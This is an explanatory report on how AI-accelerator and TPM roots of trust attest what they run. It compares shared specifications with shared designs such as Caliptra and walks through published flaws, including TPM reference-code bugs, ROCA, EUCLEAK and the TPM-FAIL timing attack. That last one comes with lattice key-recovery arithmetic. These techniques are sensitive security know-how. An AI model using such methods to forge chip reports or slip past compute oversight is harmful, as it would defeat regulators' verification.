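# Shared design versus shared specification for security hardware across chip vendors: Caliptra and the TPM

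## What chip vendors can share, and what consistent assurance means

A root of trust is the small part of a chip that all its other security checks rely on and that nothing else checks. Many server processors, network cards and AI accelerators contain one. It is needed because an outsider who wants to know what code a machine is running has to rely on the machine's own report, and an attacker who controls the machine's software can falsify that report. *Roots of Trust* (2016), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines them as highly reliable components that perform specific, critical security functions. Designers often build them in hardware so that malware cannot tamper with them.

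Chip vendors can cooperate on security hardware by agreeing on a written specification and each building their own version, or by sharing the design itself. The Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a component that stores keys and records what a computer booted, is built to a shared specification. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium, writes the specification, and different companies make the products. Caliptra is a shared design for an open-source root of trust, including the circuit description and code, that vendors build into their own data-centre chips.

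The choice matters for AI governance because several proposed rules depend on chips reporting truthfully. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses hardware that could report how much computation a training run used, which chips took part and where they are. It also warns that the attackers may include states. Nvidia dominates AI chip design, so a regulator could start with its products alone. But Google and Microsoft design their own data-centre chips, and AMD sells competing ones. If one vendor's reports are sound and another's are easy to forge, anyone who wants to evade the rules will buy from the second.

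### How a chip proves what it is running

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI accelerator, illustrates the steps. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs most of them from driver code, patents and intercepted messages, because Nvidia documents little of the process publicly.

The sequence starts with the boot ROM, the first code a chip runs, which is fixed in the silicon during manufacturing and can't be replaced. Everything after it is firmware, the low-level software that controls a device's hardware. Nvidia can update much of the H100's firmware by shipping a new driver. On the H100, the boot ROM of a small security processor checks Nvidia's digital signature on that processor's firmware. The security processor then checks the signature on the first replaceable code for a second processor, which manages the rest of the chip. That code checks the larger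 management program before starting it. Each stage after the boot ROM runs only if the previous stage accepts its signature.

Signature checks keep out code that Nvidia never signed, but they don't show a distant party which signed version is running, and an old version may have a known vulnerability. So the chip also measures its code. A measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the code changes. In measured boot, each stage measures the next before starting it. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an overview by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues from the Internet's main standards body, adds that a stage must not be able to alter the record the previous stage made of it. Otherwise malicious code could overwrite its own fingerprint with the fingerprint of legitimate code.

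The last step lets outsiders check the measurements. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique secret into fuses on the chip. As far as Gu and colleagues could establish, only one security engine can read it. The chip derives an attestation key from this secret and measurements of its firmware, so different firmware leads to a different key. The chip uses this key to sign a report of 64 records, each containing the hash of one component or setting. A chain of five certificates connects the key to Nvidia's root certificate.

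The verifier, the party checking the report, first replaces the root certificate in that chain with its own copy, in case a compromised driver has supplied a false one. It also checks with an Nvidia service that every certificate in the chain is still valid. Then it compares the 64 hashes with "golden" values from files that Nvidia has signed. If any hash doesn't match, the verifier concludes that the chip is not in the expected state.

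Attestation is a chip's signed statement about its identity and the code it is running. Nvidia has kept this arrangement in its newer Blackwell chips. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a signed measurement that again leads back to the manufacturer's root of trust. Birkholz and colleagues distinguish the verifier from the relying party, which acts on the verifier's result. Under a chip rule, the relying party would be a regulator or a treaty partner. Birkholz and colleagues also distinguish trustworthiness, a quality of the system, from trust, a choice someone makes about it. A regulator can choose to trust five vendors equally even when their chips are not equally trustworthy.

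All of this assumes that the root of trust works. Someone who extracts the attestation key, or gets the boot ROM to accept unsigned code, can produce reports that pass every check above. Ordinary programming errors can open either route, and so can two subtler kinds of attack:

- A side channel is information that leaks through timing, power use or radiation rather than through a component's outputs. An attacker who measures precisely how long a chip takes to sign something may be able to work out the key.
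- Fault injection means disturbing a chip, for example through its supply voltage, so that it skips or corrupts a security check. The threat model in the Caliptra specification from CHIPS Alliance (2024), the open-hardware group that hosts the project, lists clock, voltage, electromagnetic and optical methods, and singles out decisions made early in boot as targets.

Both attacks depend on the physical circuit as well as its logic. Two chips running the same code can therefore differ in how much information they leak or how easily a voltage dip causes a fault.

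### The levels at which vendors can share

Chip vendors can share a root of trust at different levels, from agreeing on the layout of a message to buying the same part from the same supplier. Understanding these levels requires the term RTL (register-transfer level), which means the source description of a digital circuit. Engineers write RTL much as programmers write code, and software tools turn it into a physical layout for a particular manufacturing process.

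| Level | What vendors have in common | What each vendor still does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message formats | How a verifier asks for a report and how the chip replies | Everything inside the chip | SPDM, a device-security protocol that the H100 uses and Caliptra supports |
| Required behaviour | Which commands a component must accept and what each must do | Writes the code and designs the circuit | The TPM specification |
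| Sample code | A working program to copy, adapt or ignore | Designs the hardware, and rewrites as much of the code as it likes | The TPM reference code |
| RTL and firmware | The circuit's logic and the code that runs on it | Produces the layout, adds physical defences, installs keys | Caliptra |
| Physical layout | The finished geometry for one manufacturing process | Connects it to the rest of the chip, installs keys | A "hard" design block licensed from a supplier |
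| Finished chip | The same part from the same maker | Designs the board around it | A TPM on its own chip |

Some H100 systems also contain an example of the last level. Gu and colleagues cite an Nvidia engineer's account that these systems have a separate controller, made by Microchip, which comes first in the chain and helps check the security processor's firmware. Vendors can also share one level without sharing the next. The H100 and a Caliptra-based chip can both use SPDM messages while having nothing else in common, so a verifier's ability to read both replies is not evidence of how well either chip protects its key.

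Vendors further down the table share more of their work, and therefore more of their mistakes. Sharing also makes review less work, because an expert only has to examine a shared circuit once for all the vendors that use it.

TPM vendors mainly share required behaviour, but they can also share copied code. Part 4 of the TPM standard (ISO/IEC, 2015) contains C code for a TPM's supporting routines and lets a vendor replace any of it with code that gives similar results. The Trusted Computing Group also publishes an official reference implementation (working code that accompanies a specification), with complete source and a simulator. Its licence, in the Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), lets anyone reproduce the code in the specification and build on it. Google's engineers did so by converting the specification's PDF files to text and extracting the C code.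 So the label "TPM" doesn't indicate whether two companies' TPMs have independent code or largely the same code.

A TPM also covers less of the boot process than the H100's own mechanisms do. It doesn't measure anything itself, as Birkholz and colleagues point out, so another component has to send it the measurements. Two machines with identical TPMs can therefore differ in whether the measurements recorded in them are accurate.

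Caliptra provides shared RTL and firmware, and CHIPS Alliance intends vendors to adopt both "as-is, without modification". It does not cover the two lowest rows in the table. The specification leaves out adapting the design to a factory's process, physical countermeasures, analog circuits, testing after manufacture, and certification. It strongly recommends defences against fault injection and power analysis but does not require them. The integrator, the chip vendor that builds Caliptra into its own chip, is responsible for the rest. It also runs the certificate authority that gives each chip its identity, and its boot code must pass Caliptra accurate measurements of whatever ran first. Neither model fully determines what chips have in common, since some TPMs share code that their specification does not require them to share, and Caliptra chips differ in the parts the common design does not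 cover.

### Three meanings of "consistent"

The companies behind Caliptra state two aims, consistency and transparency. Their slides at the Hot Chips (2023) conference on processor design show a server in which components have different kinds of root of trust or none at all. The companies call this variety a "massive drain" on operations and on the customer's experience. The complaint is fair, but it mostly concerns chips that work differently. A rule that someone will try to evade depends on whether the chips resist attack equally well and whether anyone can show that they do.

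One definition in NIST's *Security Assurance* entry is "grounds for justified confidence" that a security claim holds. Another requires functions that perform correctly, protection against accidental errors, and enough resistance to deliberate attempts to bypass them. Together, these definitions cover both the protection and the evidence for it, and a chip can have one without the other. For example, Gu and colleagues probed about 4.2 million register locations on Nvidia's H100 with its confidential-computing mode switched on, working from the host computer's side, where an attacker might sit. Almost all returned zero, as they should if the chip's firewall works, but 1,042 returned other values, and no public document explains what all of those registers do. All 1,042 may be harmless, and Nvidia may have excellent reasons for each, but an outsider has no way to confirm this.

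Open RTL considerably improves the evidence of a chip's protection because anyone can read the design, but it doesn't show how well a given integrator laid out the circuit. Consistent assurance, in the broad sense, means that different vendors' chips offer similar protection and similar evidence of that protection. People who ask for it may want any of three things.

A *high minimum* means that even the worst vendor's chips are hard to attack. This is the natural requirement for export controls, because a smuggler who can choose between chips will choose the weakest.

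A *small spread* means that the best and worst vendors are close together. This is practical for regulators because they can write one acceptance rule and run one set of tests, without judging each product separately.

A *low chance of joint failure* means one discovery is unlikely to break every vendor's chips at once. This would matter a great deal to two states that verify a treaty through chip reports, since a joint failure would leave them with no working reports.

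A small example shows how these differ. Suppose vendors A and B each supply half of a fleet, and a vendor's chips "fail" if somebody finds a practical way to forge their reports while the chips are in service. The probabilities below are invented. In the first row, the vendors work separately and their failures are independent. In the other two rows, they share a design, and every failure comes from the shared part.

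| Arrangement | A fails | B fails | Worst vendor | Spread | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate designs | 2% | 10% | 10% | 8 points | 0.2% |
| Good shared design | 5% | 5% | 5% | 0 | 5% |
| Poor shared design | 12% | 12% | 12% | 0 | 12% |

Moving from separate designs to the good shared one halves the risk at the worst vendor and removes the spread between vendors, but makes joint failure 25 times as likely. The poor shared design also removes the spread, but it raises both the risk at the worst vendor and the chance of joint failure compared with separate designs, so uniformity on its own is not worth much.

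Which of the first two rows is better depends on what the reports are for. If a single forgeable chip is enough to defeat the rule, the good shared design is better, because the chance that at least one vendor fails is 5%, compared with 11.8% for separate designs (1 − 0.98 × 0.90). If the rule can still work with reports from only one sound vendor, separate designs are better by a larger ratio, because the chance that both vendors fail is 0.2%, compared with 5% for the shared design.

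The example simplifies real hardware. TPM vendors that copy the same sample code do not fail independently, which raises the 0.2%. Caliptra integrators add their own layout, keys and boot code, which restores some of the spread that the shared design removed. The size of each correction depends on where flaws have occurred in practice.

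## The TPM: a common specification, separate products and copied code

Every maker of a current TPM works from the TPM 2.0 Library Specification. The Trusted Computing Group released it in October 2014 and has revised it several times since. The latest edition, according to the Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library* page, is version 185, from March 2026. ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, adopted an earlier edition in 2015 as a standard in four parts:

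- Part 1, *Architecture*, explains how a TPM works, including its keys, its registers and the sessions in which software talks to it.
- Part 2, *Structures*, gives the exact format of the data that goes in and out.
- Part 3, *Commands*, lists each command with its inputs, its outputs and C code for what it does.
- Part 4, *Supporting Routines*, contains the C code that the commands rely on, such as the code for signing and decryption.

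The way a TPM records a boot shows what this achieves. The record sits in a set of registers that software can't write to directly. Software can only send a measurement and ask the TPM to "extend" a register with it. The TPM then calculates

new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

where H is a hash function and ‖ means joining two strings of bytes end to end. The result depends on every measurement so far and on their order. Malicious code that starts late in the boot can therefore add to the record, but it can't remove what came before. Another command, TPM2_Quote, makes the TPM sign the register values together with a random number from the verifier, which prevents anyone from sending an old report again.

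The specification fixes this formula. If an Infineon TPM and an AMD TPM receive the same measurements and use the same hash function, their registers end up with the same values. A verifier can check both with one program.

The library contains more commands and algorithms than most devices need, so the Trusted Computing Group also publishes platform profiles that specify what a TPM in a particular kind of machine must support. The group's *TCG PC Client Platform TPM Profile Specification for TPM 2.0* (2025), a draft of the profile for personal computers, contains tables of commands, algorithms and elliptic curves. Since 2017 the profile has also covered I2C, a simple electrical connection between chips.

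A discrete TPM is a separate chip on the motherboard. A firmware TPM is a program on a security processor inside the main chip. Virtual TPMs are ordinary software that gives each virtual machine on a server its own TPM. All three can satisfy the specification because they can accept the same commands and return the same responses.

### What the text leaves to each vendor

The specification says what a TPM must answer, but very little about how the TPM arrives at the answer. Four omissions matter for security.

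The TPM specification lets vendors decide how long operations take. Two TPMs can return equally valid signatures while one takes a constant time and the other takes slightly longer for some keys. Researchers used such a timing difference to recover the private key of a certified chip. Vendors also choose the memory layout, including where an incoming command is stored and what sits next to it. They decide how the TPM resists physical attack as well. A discrete TPM can have its own tamper-resistant package, whereas a firmware TPM depends on the defences of the processor around it. Vendors also decide how updates reach a TPM that is already in use.

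The published code doesn't settle these matters either. According to ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Trusted Platform Module Library* (2015), the code wasn't written to meet any particular level of conformance, and the standard doesn't require a TPM to meet one. A buyer who wants evidence of a product's strength has to look to certification.

### What certification examines

Common Criteria is an international scheme for evaluating security products. The vendor pays a licensed laboratory to examine the product against a list of security requirements. The Trusted Computing Group wrote the list for TPMs, which is called a "protection profile". The laboratory studies the design documents, repeats some of the vendor's tests and tries to break the product. A national authority then reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. Infosecurity Magazine's *German Federal Government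 Certifies Infineon TPM* describes an early case, in which Germany's Federal Office for Information Security certified Infineon's OPTIGA TPM at a level called EAL4+.

The number in that label, from 1 to 7, describes how thoroughly the laboratory examined the design and its development. The plus sign means that the vendor added requirements beyond the standard package. These often concern how capable an attacker the laboratory imitates, so two products labelled "EAL4+" may have faced quite different attacks. The Trusted Computing Group asks for resistance to a "moderate" attacker. STMicroelectronics says in a company announcement in EEJournal that its newer TPMs have passed the scheme's most stringent vulnerability analysis.

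FIPS 140 is a US government standard for cryptographic modules. Accredited laboratories test whether a module implements approved algorithms correctly, handles its keys properly and checks itself for errors. NIST and its Canadian counterpart then issue the certificate. The standard has four levels, and level 1 requires almost no physical protection. In June 2024, the Trusted Computing Group published guidance on meeting the newest version, FIPS 140-3. The guidance concentrates on level 1, according to Security Systems News' *New TCG guidance protects data in fed systems*. All certificates under the previous version, FIPS 140-2, were due to expire in September 2026, according to STMicroelectronics' announcement.

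The Trusted Computing Group runs a programme of its own on top of these schemes. It is open only to members, and it has two requirements. Trusted Computing Group's *PC Client TPM Certification* (2015), which the group still has on its website, sets them out:

- The vendor runs the group's automated compliance tests on its own product and submits the results. The group checks that the results show a pass, but it "does not perform validation of the test suite execution against the product itself".
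- The vendor obtains a Common Criteria certificate at EAL4+ under the group's protection profile.

In 2026 the Trusted Computing Group lists 85 certified TPM products. A product can appear on the list as "In Progress" before it has the Common Criteria certificate if it has passed the compliance tests and the certification body has given preliminary approval.

The second requirement is much stronger because an outside laboratory does the work. The first mainly shows that the TPM will be compatible with other products. Neither requirement covers where the vendor's code came from, so a regulator can't tell from the list whether two certified TPMs have code from the same source.

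Certificates under both Common Criteria and FIPS 140 also apply to specific versions of the hardware and firmware. When a vendor fixes a flaw in the firmware, it must have the change assessed before the certificate covers the new version. Until then, an owner may have to choose between a certified version with a known flaw and a fixed version without a certificate. A rule allowing only certified TPMs would push owners towards the flawed version.

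### Two missing checks in the published code

Many vendors build on the C code in the specification. For example, the core of the virtual TPM in Google's cloud service comes from IBM's published copy of that code. In 2022 Quarkslab, a French security company, found two flaws in the specification's code while studying virtual TPMs. It confirmed both flaws in Microsoft's, VMware's and IBM's software, in the open-source library libtpms, and in one physical TPM chip.

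Both flaws are in the function that decrypts the first part of a command. The first two bytes of this part state how many bytes of data follow. The function makes two mistakes with them:

- It reads the two length bytes without checking that they exist. If the command has already ended, the TPM reads two bytes of whatever is next in memory. This is CVE-2023-1018 (CVE numbers are public labels for known vulnerabilities).
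- It forgets to subtract those two bytes when it works out how much data remains. If 100 bytes remain including the length, only 98 of them can be data, but the function accepts a stated length of 100. The TPM then overwrites two bytes beyond the end of the command. This is CVE-2023-1017.

The effect of each flaw depended on the vendor's memory layout. With the read flaw, VMware's TPM could read two bytes left over from the previous command. Microsoft's filled the unused space with zeros each time, so an attacker would read only zeros. With the write flaw, the effect depended on what the two overwritten bytes were used for. VMware set aside 65,536 bytes for a command that normally takes 4,096 at most, Microsoft set aside exactly 4,096, and a program based on libtpms set aside 4,104 in a different kind of memory. All three inherited the same mistake, but an attacker would have had to exploit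 it differently in each.

The severity of the write flaw is unclear. Microsoft rated its impact on Azure servers as low because its engineers found no reliable way to take control by overwriting two bytes. Quarkslab points out that its researchers had earlier taken control of a Google security chip by overwriting a single byte. CERT/CC's *TCG TPM2.0 implementations vulnerable to memory corruption* (2023), a notice from the vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, warns that an attacker might be able to run code inside the TPM, where the rest of the machine may not detect it. Such an attacker could make the TPM sign false reports. On hardware, however, Quarkslab demonstrated only a crash, in which a Nuvoton chip stopped responding until someone restarted the computer.

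Quarkslab found physical TPMs difficult to examine because they have no debugging interface and the firmware updates it tried to analyse were encrypted. For most physical TPMs, outsiders therefore have to rely on what the vendor tells them.

CERT/CC began asking vendors in November 2022 whether their products were affected, and published its notice on 28 February 2023. Of the 1,610 vendor entries, 8 are listed as affected, 175 as not affected and 1,427 as unknown.

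These totals are nearly useless for measuring how far the flaws spread, because CERT/CC contacted a very wide range of companies and projects, including 7-Zip, Joomla and LibreOffice. The developers of Twisted, a networking library, replied that they didn't know what the TPM 2.0 library was. Even the eight "affected" entries include the Trusted Computing Group and NetBSD, which says it is not affected. Most of the other six distribute software TPMs.

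Six companies that make physical or firmware TPMs (Infineon, Intel, Microchip, Nations, Nuvoton and STMicroelectronics) said that they were not affected, and most said that they had tested their devices. Infineon explained that its chips return an error when the read is attempted and that their internal data structure blocks the write. Nuvoton's answer needs qualifying, given Quarkslab's result. Its full statement covers "current" devices and adds that some discontinued ones may enter failure mode. Nuvoton also published a security advisory for an older chip, the NPCT65x, and Lenovo published one for the computers that contain it.

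### A third flaw, and a different set of vendors

CVE-2025-2884, published on 10 June 2025, is a flaw in a function that signs data with an HMAC key. (An HMAC is a keyed hash that lets two parties with the same secret key authenticate messages quickly.) A command tells the TPM which key and signature scheme to use, but the function didn't check that the two belong together. ALT Linux's advisory *ALT-PU-2025-8356-1* describes the problem as an HMAC key used with a scheme meant for RSA or elliptic-curve keys.

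With such a mismatch, the TPM can read up to 65,535 bytes past the end of the command, according to the Trusted Computing Group's *VRT0009 Advisory*, compared with two bytes for the earlier read flaw. An attacker might obtain secrets from the TPM's memory or make it stop working. The effect again varies by product. libtpms detects the bad read and shuts down, which leaves the virtual machine without a working TPM but reveals no data.

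CERT/CC's *Out-of-Bounds read vulnerability in TCG TPM2.0 reference implementation* (2025) covers 92 vendors. For the flaw in the reference implementation, it lists 4 as affected (AMD, Infineon, Qualcomm and the Trusted Computing Group), 11 as not affected and 77 as unknown. The labels at the top of each vendor's entry add up to 8 affected, 9 not affected and 75 unknown, because they also cover a separate CVE number for the same mistake in libtpms.

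The two notices together show how the main TPM makers fared:

| Vendor | 2023 flaws | 2025 flaw |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | Unknown | Affected |
| Infineon | Not affected | Affected |
| Intel | Not affected | Unknown |
| Microchip | Not affected | Not affected |
| Nations | Not affected | Unknown |
| Nuvoton | Not affected (some discontinued chips may fail) | Unknown |
| STMicroelectronics | Not affected | Unknown |

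"Unknown" covers several situations. CERT/CC's machine-readable version of the notice links to an STMicroelectronics bulletin whose title refers to the "inapplicability" of the flaw to its TPMs, so the company probably isn't affected. The GCVE vulnerability database links the flaw to an Intel advisory, which suggests that Intel had something to announce. For Nations and Nuvoton, "unknown" may mean that they never replied. Anyone checking a fleet with TPMs from several vendors would have to look into each of these cases individually.

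In 2023 Infineon reported, after a code review and a practical test, that its chips resisted both flaws in the reference code. In October 2025 it reported that the third flaw may affect several models of its OPTIGA TPMs, the product family that the German authority had certified. Infineon had probably rewritten the command-handling code but kept the signing routine, or something close to it. The Trusted Computing Group allows this selective copying, whereas Caliptra's sponsors want integrators to use the common code unmodified. A TPM can therefore contain only part of the reference code and share some flaws with competitors' products but not others.

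The 2025 flaw was in the code, not the specification text. The Trusted Computing Group's *Errata for TCG Trusted Platform Module Library* (2026) marks each correction as applying to the "specification text", the "code" or both, and it marks the correction for this flaw as "code" only. A vendor that wrote its own signing routine from the text had no particular reason to make this mistake. The correction also applies to the November 2019 edition, so the flawed code had been available to copy for years.

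In the two-vendor example, separate designs failed together only 0.2% of the time because their failures were independent. AMD, Infineon and Qualcomm are separate companies with separate hardware, yet one missing check affected all three. The damage appears to have been limited. An attacker needs access to the machine and the ability to send commands to its TPM, and the US cybersecurity agency's assessment in CIRCL's *CVE-2025-2884 (GCVE-0-2025-2884)* (2025) records no known exploitation. But an operator trying to cheat a regulator has access to its own machines, so the need for local access offers less protection under a chip rule than in ordinary computer security.

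### From the erratum to the owner

When the Trusted Computing Group corrects its code, each vendor has to make the same correction in its own version, and the fix then has to reach the machine before the TPM changes. AMD's firmware TPM shows how many steps this takes.

The Trusted Computing Group published the correction on 10 June 2025 as an erratum, a note attached to the existing specification. Errata aren't binding until a later edition includes them, so the group told vendors about the mistake without changing the standard's requirements.

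AMD published a bulletin the same day, *TPM Reference Implementation*, confirming that its firmware TPM had the flaw. AMD supplies the fix to computer and motherboard makers in a package of low-level startup firmware. They build this into a BIOS update for each of their models, which the owner then installs. In the bulletin, AMD tells owners to contact their computer's manufacturer. Sometimes the manufacturer gets its BIOS software from another company. One such supplier, Phoenix, told CERT/CC that its customers may ask it to include a TPM update in the package it supplies.

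AMD's *TPM Reference Implementation* gives a date for each package. For the Ryzen 9000 desktop processors, the sequence was:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2024 | AMD gives manufacturers a package that repairs the firmware TPM |
| 29 January 2025 | CERT/CC notifies the Trusted Computing Group of the flaw |
| 5 February 2025 | CERT/CC notifies AMD |
| 30 May 2025 | AMD gives manufacturers a second package, which also repairs the Pluton TPM |
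| 10 June 2025 | The Trusted Computing Group publishes the erratum, and AMD publishes its bulletin |
| After 10 June 2025 | Owners learn of the flaw and install a BIOS update, if their manufacturer has released one |

Oddly, AMD released its first repair more than four months before CERT/CC recorded telling anyone. Somebody may have told AMD privately, or AMD may have changed the code for another reason; the bulletin contains no explanation. Either way, some owners had the repair for months without knowing they needed it.

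The second package was necessary because these processors support both AMD's own TPM and one that runs on Pluton, a security processor that Microsoft designed. Both had the flaw, and their repairs came more than eight months apart. In a newer product, the Ryzen 9000HX, only the Pluton TPM had the flaw, and AMD released the repair on 18 June 2025.

AMD released fixes across its products over nearly ten months, from 11 September 2024 to 7 July 2025. Owners of Ryzen 5000 desktop processors had to wait until at least 30 April 2025. AMD released fixes for several of its processors for industrial equipment only after the flaw was public.

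Other records of the flaw don't always match AMD's dates. *PT-2025-24896*, an entry in the security company Positive Technologies' vulnerability database, dates AMD's original repair to 2022, about two years before the first date in AMD's own table. AMD's dates also end when the manufacturers receive each package, and there is much less information about what happens after that. Nobody publishes how many owners installed the update, and some owners have a reason to delay. In its 2023 notice, CERT/CC warned that a manufacturer may require the owner to reset the TPM to its factory settings during an update, and a reset erases keys the owner has stored there.

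Other vendors responded at different times. According to Rapid7's *Microsoft Windows* (2025), Microsoft released a Windows fix on 14 October 2025. That was four months after the flaw became public. Infineon's statement to CERT/CC is dated 30 October, almost nine months after CERT/CC contacted the company.

This makes even a well-understood flaw awkward for a verifier to handle. A signed TPM quote includes a firmware version number, so in principle the verifier can reject TPMs that still have the flaw. But one correction to the shared code became dozens of separate repairs with separate version numbers, so the verifier needs to know which versions are safe for each product of each vendor. Infineon alone gives different version numbers for four groups of chips, and AMD's table has more than thirty rows.

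The Trusted Computing Group continues to find errors in its code. It added four entries to the errata in February 2026. In August it published *Errata for TCG Trusted Platform Module Library v184* (2026), which again labels entries on RSA decryption and on removing objects from memory as "code". An erratum isn't necessarily a security flaw, but each of these gives vendors that copied the code something to check.

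### ROCA and EUCLEAK: one supplier, many products

Many products can also end up with the same flaw because they use the same vendor's code. Infineon supplies security chips for laptops, identity cards, passports and login keys, and many of these chips have used the same Infineon cryptographic library. Researchers have found two serious flaws in Infineon's cryptographic code. Both affected TPMs, and neither was related to the Trusted Computing Group's code.

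Nemec, Sýs and colleagues published the first, known as ROCA, in 2017. An RSA key depends on two large secret prime numbers, and its security relies on nobody being able to work them out from their product, which is public. To generate primes quickly, Infineon's library only considered numbers of the form

p = k · M + (65537^a mod M)

where M is a fixed product of small primes, and k and a are random. The results were genuine primes and the keys worked normally. But there were far fewer possibilities than there should have been, and the pattern was visible in the public key. An attacker could identify a weak key and then calculate the private key from the public one, without ever touching the device. The researchers estimated that this would take at most about 97 days on one processor core for a 1,024-bit key and about 140 years for a 2,048-bit key. An attacker can divide the work among thousands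 of cores, so the second figure is within reach of a well-funded organisation. The flaw affected TPMs in laptops from several manufacturers and roughly 750,000 Estonian identity cards.

Thomas Roche of NinjaLab, a French security company, published EUCLEAK in 2024. It concerns ECDSA, a signature method based on elliptic curves. Each ECDSA signature uses a fresh secret number, called a nonce, and the device has to calculate the nonce's inverse. In Infineon's code, the time this calculation took depended on secret values. Roche measured the radiation from a YubiKey, a popular login key with an Infineon chip inside, and recovered the nonce. The private key d then follows from simple arithmetic:

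d = (s · n − h) / r (mod q)

Here n is the nonce, h is the hash of the signed message, r and s are the two halves of the signature, and q is a public constant. The attacker needs physical access to the device, equipment costing around €10,000 and considerable skill. Roche showed that Infineon's TPMs had the same weakness. He says it went unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels.

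Both cases weaken the assurance that a certificate offers. ROCA's keys would pass any functional test, since their factors were prime and their signatures were valid. EUCLEAK is more troubling, because high-level Common Criteria evaluations specifically test for side channels. But the eighty evaluations were not all independent, because a laboratory can often rely on earlier results when a vendor reuses a library. An oversight in the first evaluation may then persist through the rest.

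ROCA and EUCLEAK also show that counting brands is a poor way to measure diversity. They are separate flaws by origin, because each came from one vendor's work. But a company that bought laptops from three manufacturers in 2016 to avoid depending on one of them could have had the same Infineon TPM in all three. Repairs depended on the product. Infineon could fix ROCA in its TPMs with new firmware, after which owners had to replace the weak keys. YubiKeys don't accept firmware updates, so owners who wanted to get rid of EUCLEAK had to buy new ones.

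## TPM-FAIL and the attacks on firmware TPMs

Roche needed a radiation probe next to the chip to carry out EUCLEAK. Five years earlier, Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues had recovered private keys from TPMs using only timing measurements, in one case over a network. *TPM-FAIL* (2020) describes how they timed signing on TPMs from four vendors. They recovered keys from Intel's firmware TPM and from a discrete TPM made by STMicroelectronics, but not from the Infineon and Nuvoton chips. They disclosed the results in 2019 and presented them at USENIX Security the following year.

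### Timing four vendors' TPMs

TPMs are slow. Intel's runs on a small controller in the computer's chipset and takes about 130 milliseconds to produce one elliptic-curve signature. The main processor goes through billions of clock cycles per second, so software running on it can time the TPM very precisely. Moghimi and colleagues timed TPMs this way on eight computers. At first they used keys they already knew, which let them work out each signature's nonce (a secret number newly generated for that signature) and check whether the signing time depended on it.

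To sign, a TPM multiplies a fixed point on the elliptic curve by the nonce. The code can save time by skipping any zeros at the front of the nonce, just as someone multiplying by 0047 on paper would ignore the first two digits. The signature is still correct, but signing takes less time when the nonce has more leading zeros.

The STMicroelectronics chip appeared to work bit by bit. Each extra leading zero shortened signing by about 200,000 cycles of the main processor, or roughly 0.2%. Intel's TPM appeared to work in groups of four bits, and each group of leading zeros shortened signing by about a millisecond.

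| TPM | Type | Computers | Elliptic-curve (ECDSA) signing | RSA signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | Firmware | 5 | Faster for short nonces; key recovered | Time varies with the key, but too little leaks to recover it |
| STMicroelectronics | Discrete | 1 | Faster for short nonces; key recovered | Fairly uniform |
| Infineon | Discrete | 1 | Time varies, but with no usable link to the nonce | Fairly uniform |
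| Nuvoton | Discrete | 1 | Constant | Time varies with the key, but too little leaks to recover it |

Intel's TPM had the same leak in a second signature method, ECSchnorr. The researchers tested it with the TPM's quote command, which signs the boot record for a remote verifier, so the leak directly affected attestation. ECSchnorr signing ran about 1.4 times as fast as ECDSA, which suggests that Intel wrote the two routines separately and took the same shortcut in both.

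### From short nonces to a private key

An ECDSA signature consists of two numbers, r and s. The TPM picks a nonce k, calculates r from it, and then calculates

s = k⁻¹(z + dr) mod n

where z is the hash of the message, d is the private key, n is a public constant of the curve, and "mod n" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by n. (The EUCLEAK formula is the same relation solved for d, with the letters n, h and q for what are here k, z and n.) Anyone who has the message and the signature knows r, s, z and n. Rearranging gives

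k = s⁻¹z + s⁻¹r · d mod n

which has two unknowns, k and d. Someone who learned one complete nonce could solve for the private key immediately. Timing gives away much less. It might show that a particular nonce starts with four zeros, which leaves the other 252 of its 256 bits unknown.

The weakness is that the same d has to fit every signature. Suppose an attacker has collected signatures whose nonces all start with four zero bits. If the attacker puts a wrong d into the equations, the resulting nonces will be scattered over the whole range, so each has only a 1 in 16 chance of starting with four zeros. The correct d gives four leading zeros every time. Each signature therefore eliminates about 15/16 of the remaining wrong keys, and with about 2²⁵⁶ possible keys, about 64 signatures (256 ÷ 4) are enough to identify the right one.

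The attacker can't test 2²⁵⁶ keys one at a time, so they use a lattice, which is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. They can arrange the equations so that one point in the grid has the secret nonces as coordinates, along with another coordinate that contains d. Because the nonces are all short, this point is much closer to the origin than a typical grid point. Standard algorithms can find such points quickly when the lattice has fewer than about a hundred dimensions, as it does here.

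The counting argument agrees well with what Moghimi and colleagues needed in practice on Intel's TPM:

| Leading zeros in the nonce | How often this happens | Signatures needed in theory | Signatures needed in practice | Total to collect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 16 | about 64 | 78 | 1,248 |
| 8 | 1 in 256 | about 32 | 34 | 8,704 |
| 12 | 1 in 4,096 | about 22 | 23 | about 94,000 |

Shorter nonces reveal more, but they are so rare that an attacker with clean timings does best with nonces that have four leading zeros. The paper's abstract gives the total of 1,248 as "about 1,300 observations".

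### What the published times measure

The time required depended on how well the attacker could measure:

| Attacker | TPM | Signatures | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator of the computer | Intel | 1,248 | 4 minutes |
| Ordinary user of the computer | Intel | 15,042 | 18 minutes |
| Another computer on the network | Intel | 44,032 | about 5 hours |
| Administrator of the computer | STMicroelectronics | 39,980 | 80 minutes |

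These are times for collecting the signatures. The abstract gives a different figure for Intel, "less than two minutes", without explanation. It can't include collection, because 1,300 signatures at 130 milliseconds each take almost three minutes. It probably refers only to the lattice calculation, which took about a minute. The 18 minutes for an ordinary user also looks too short, because 15,042 signatures at the same speed would take more than half an hour. Neither discrepancy matters much for security, since taking half an hour to recover a key is hardly worse for an attacker than taking 18 minutes.

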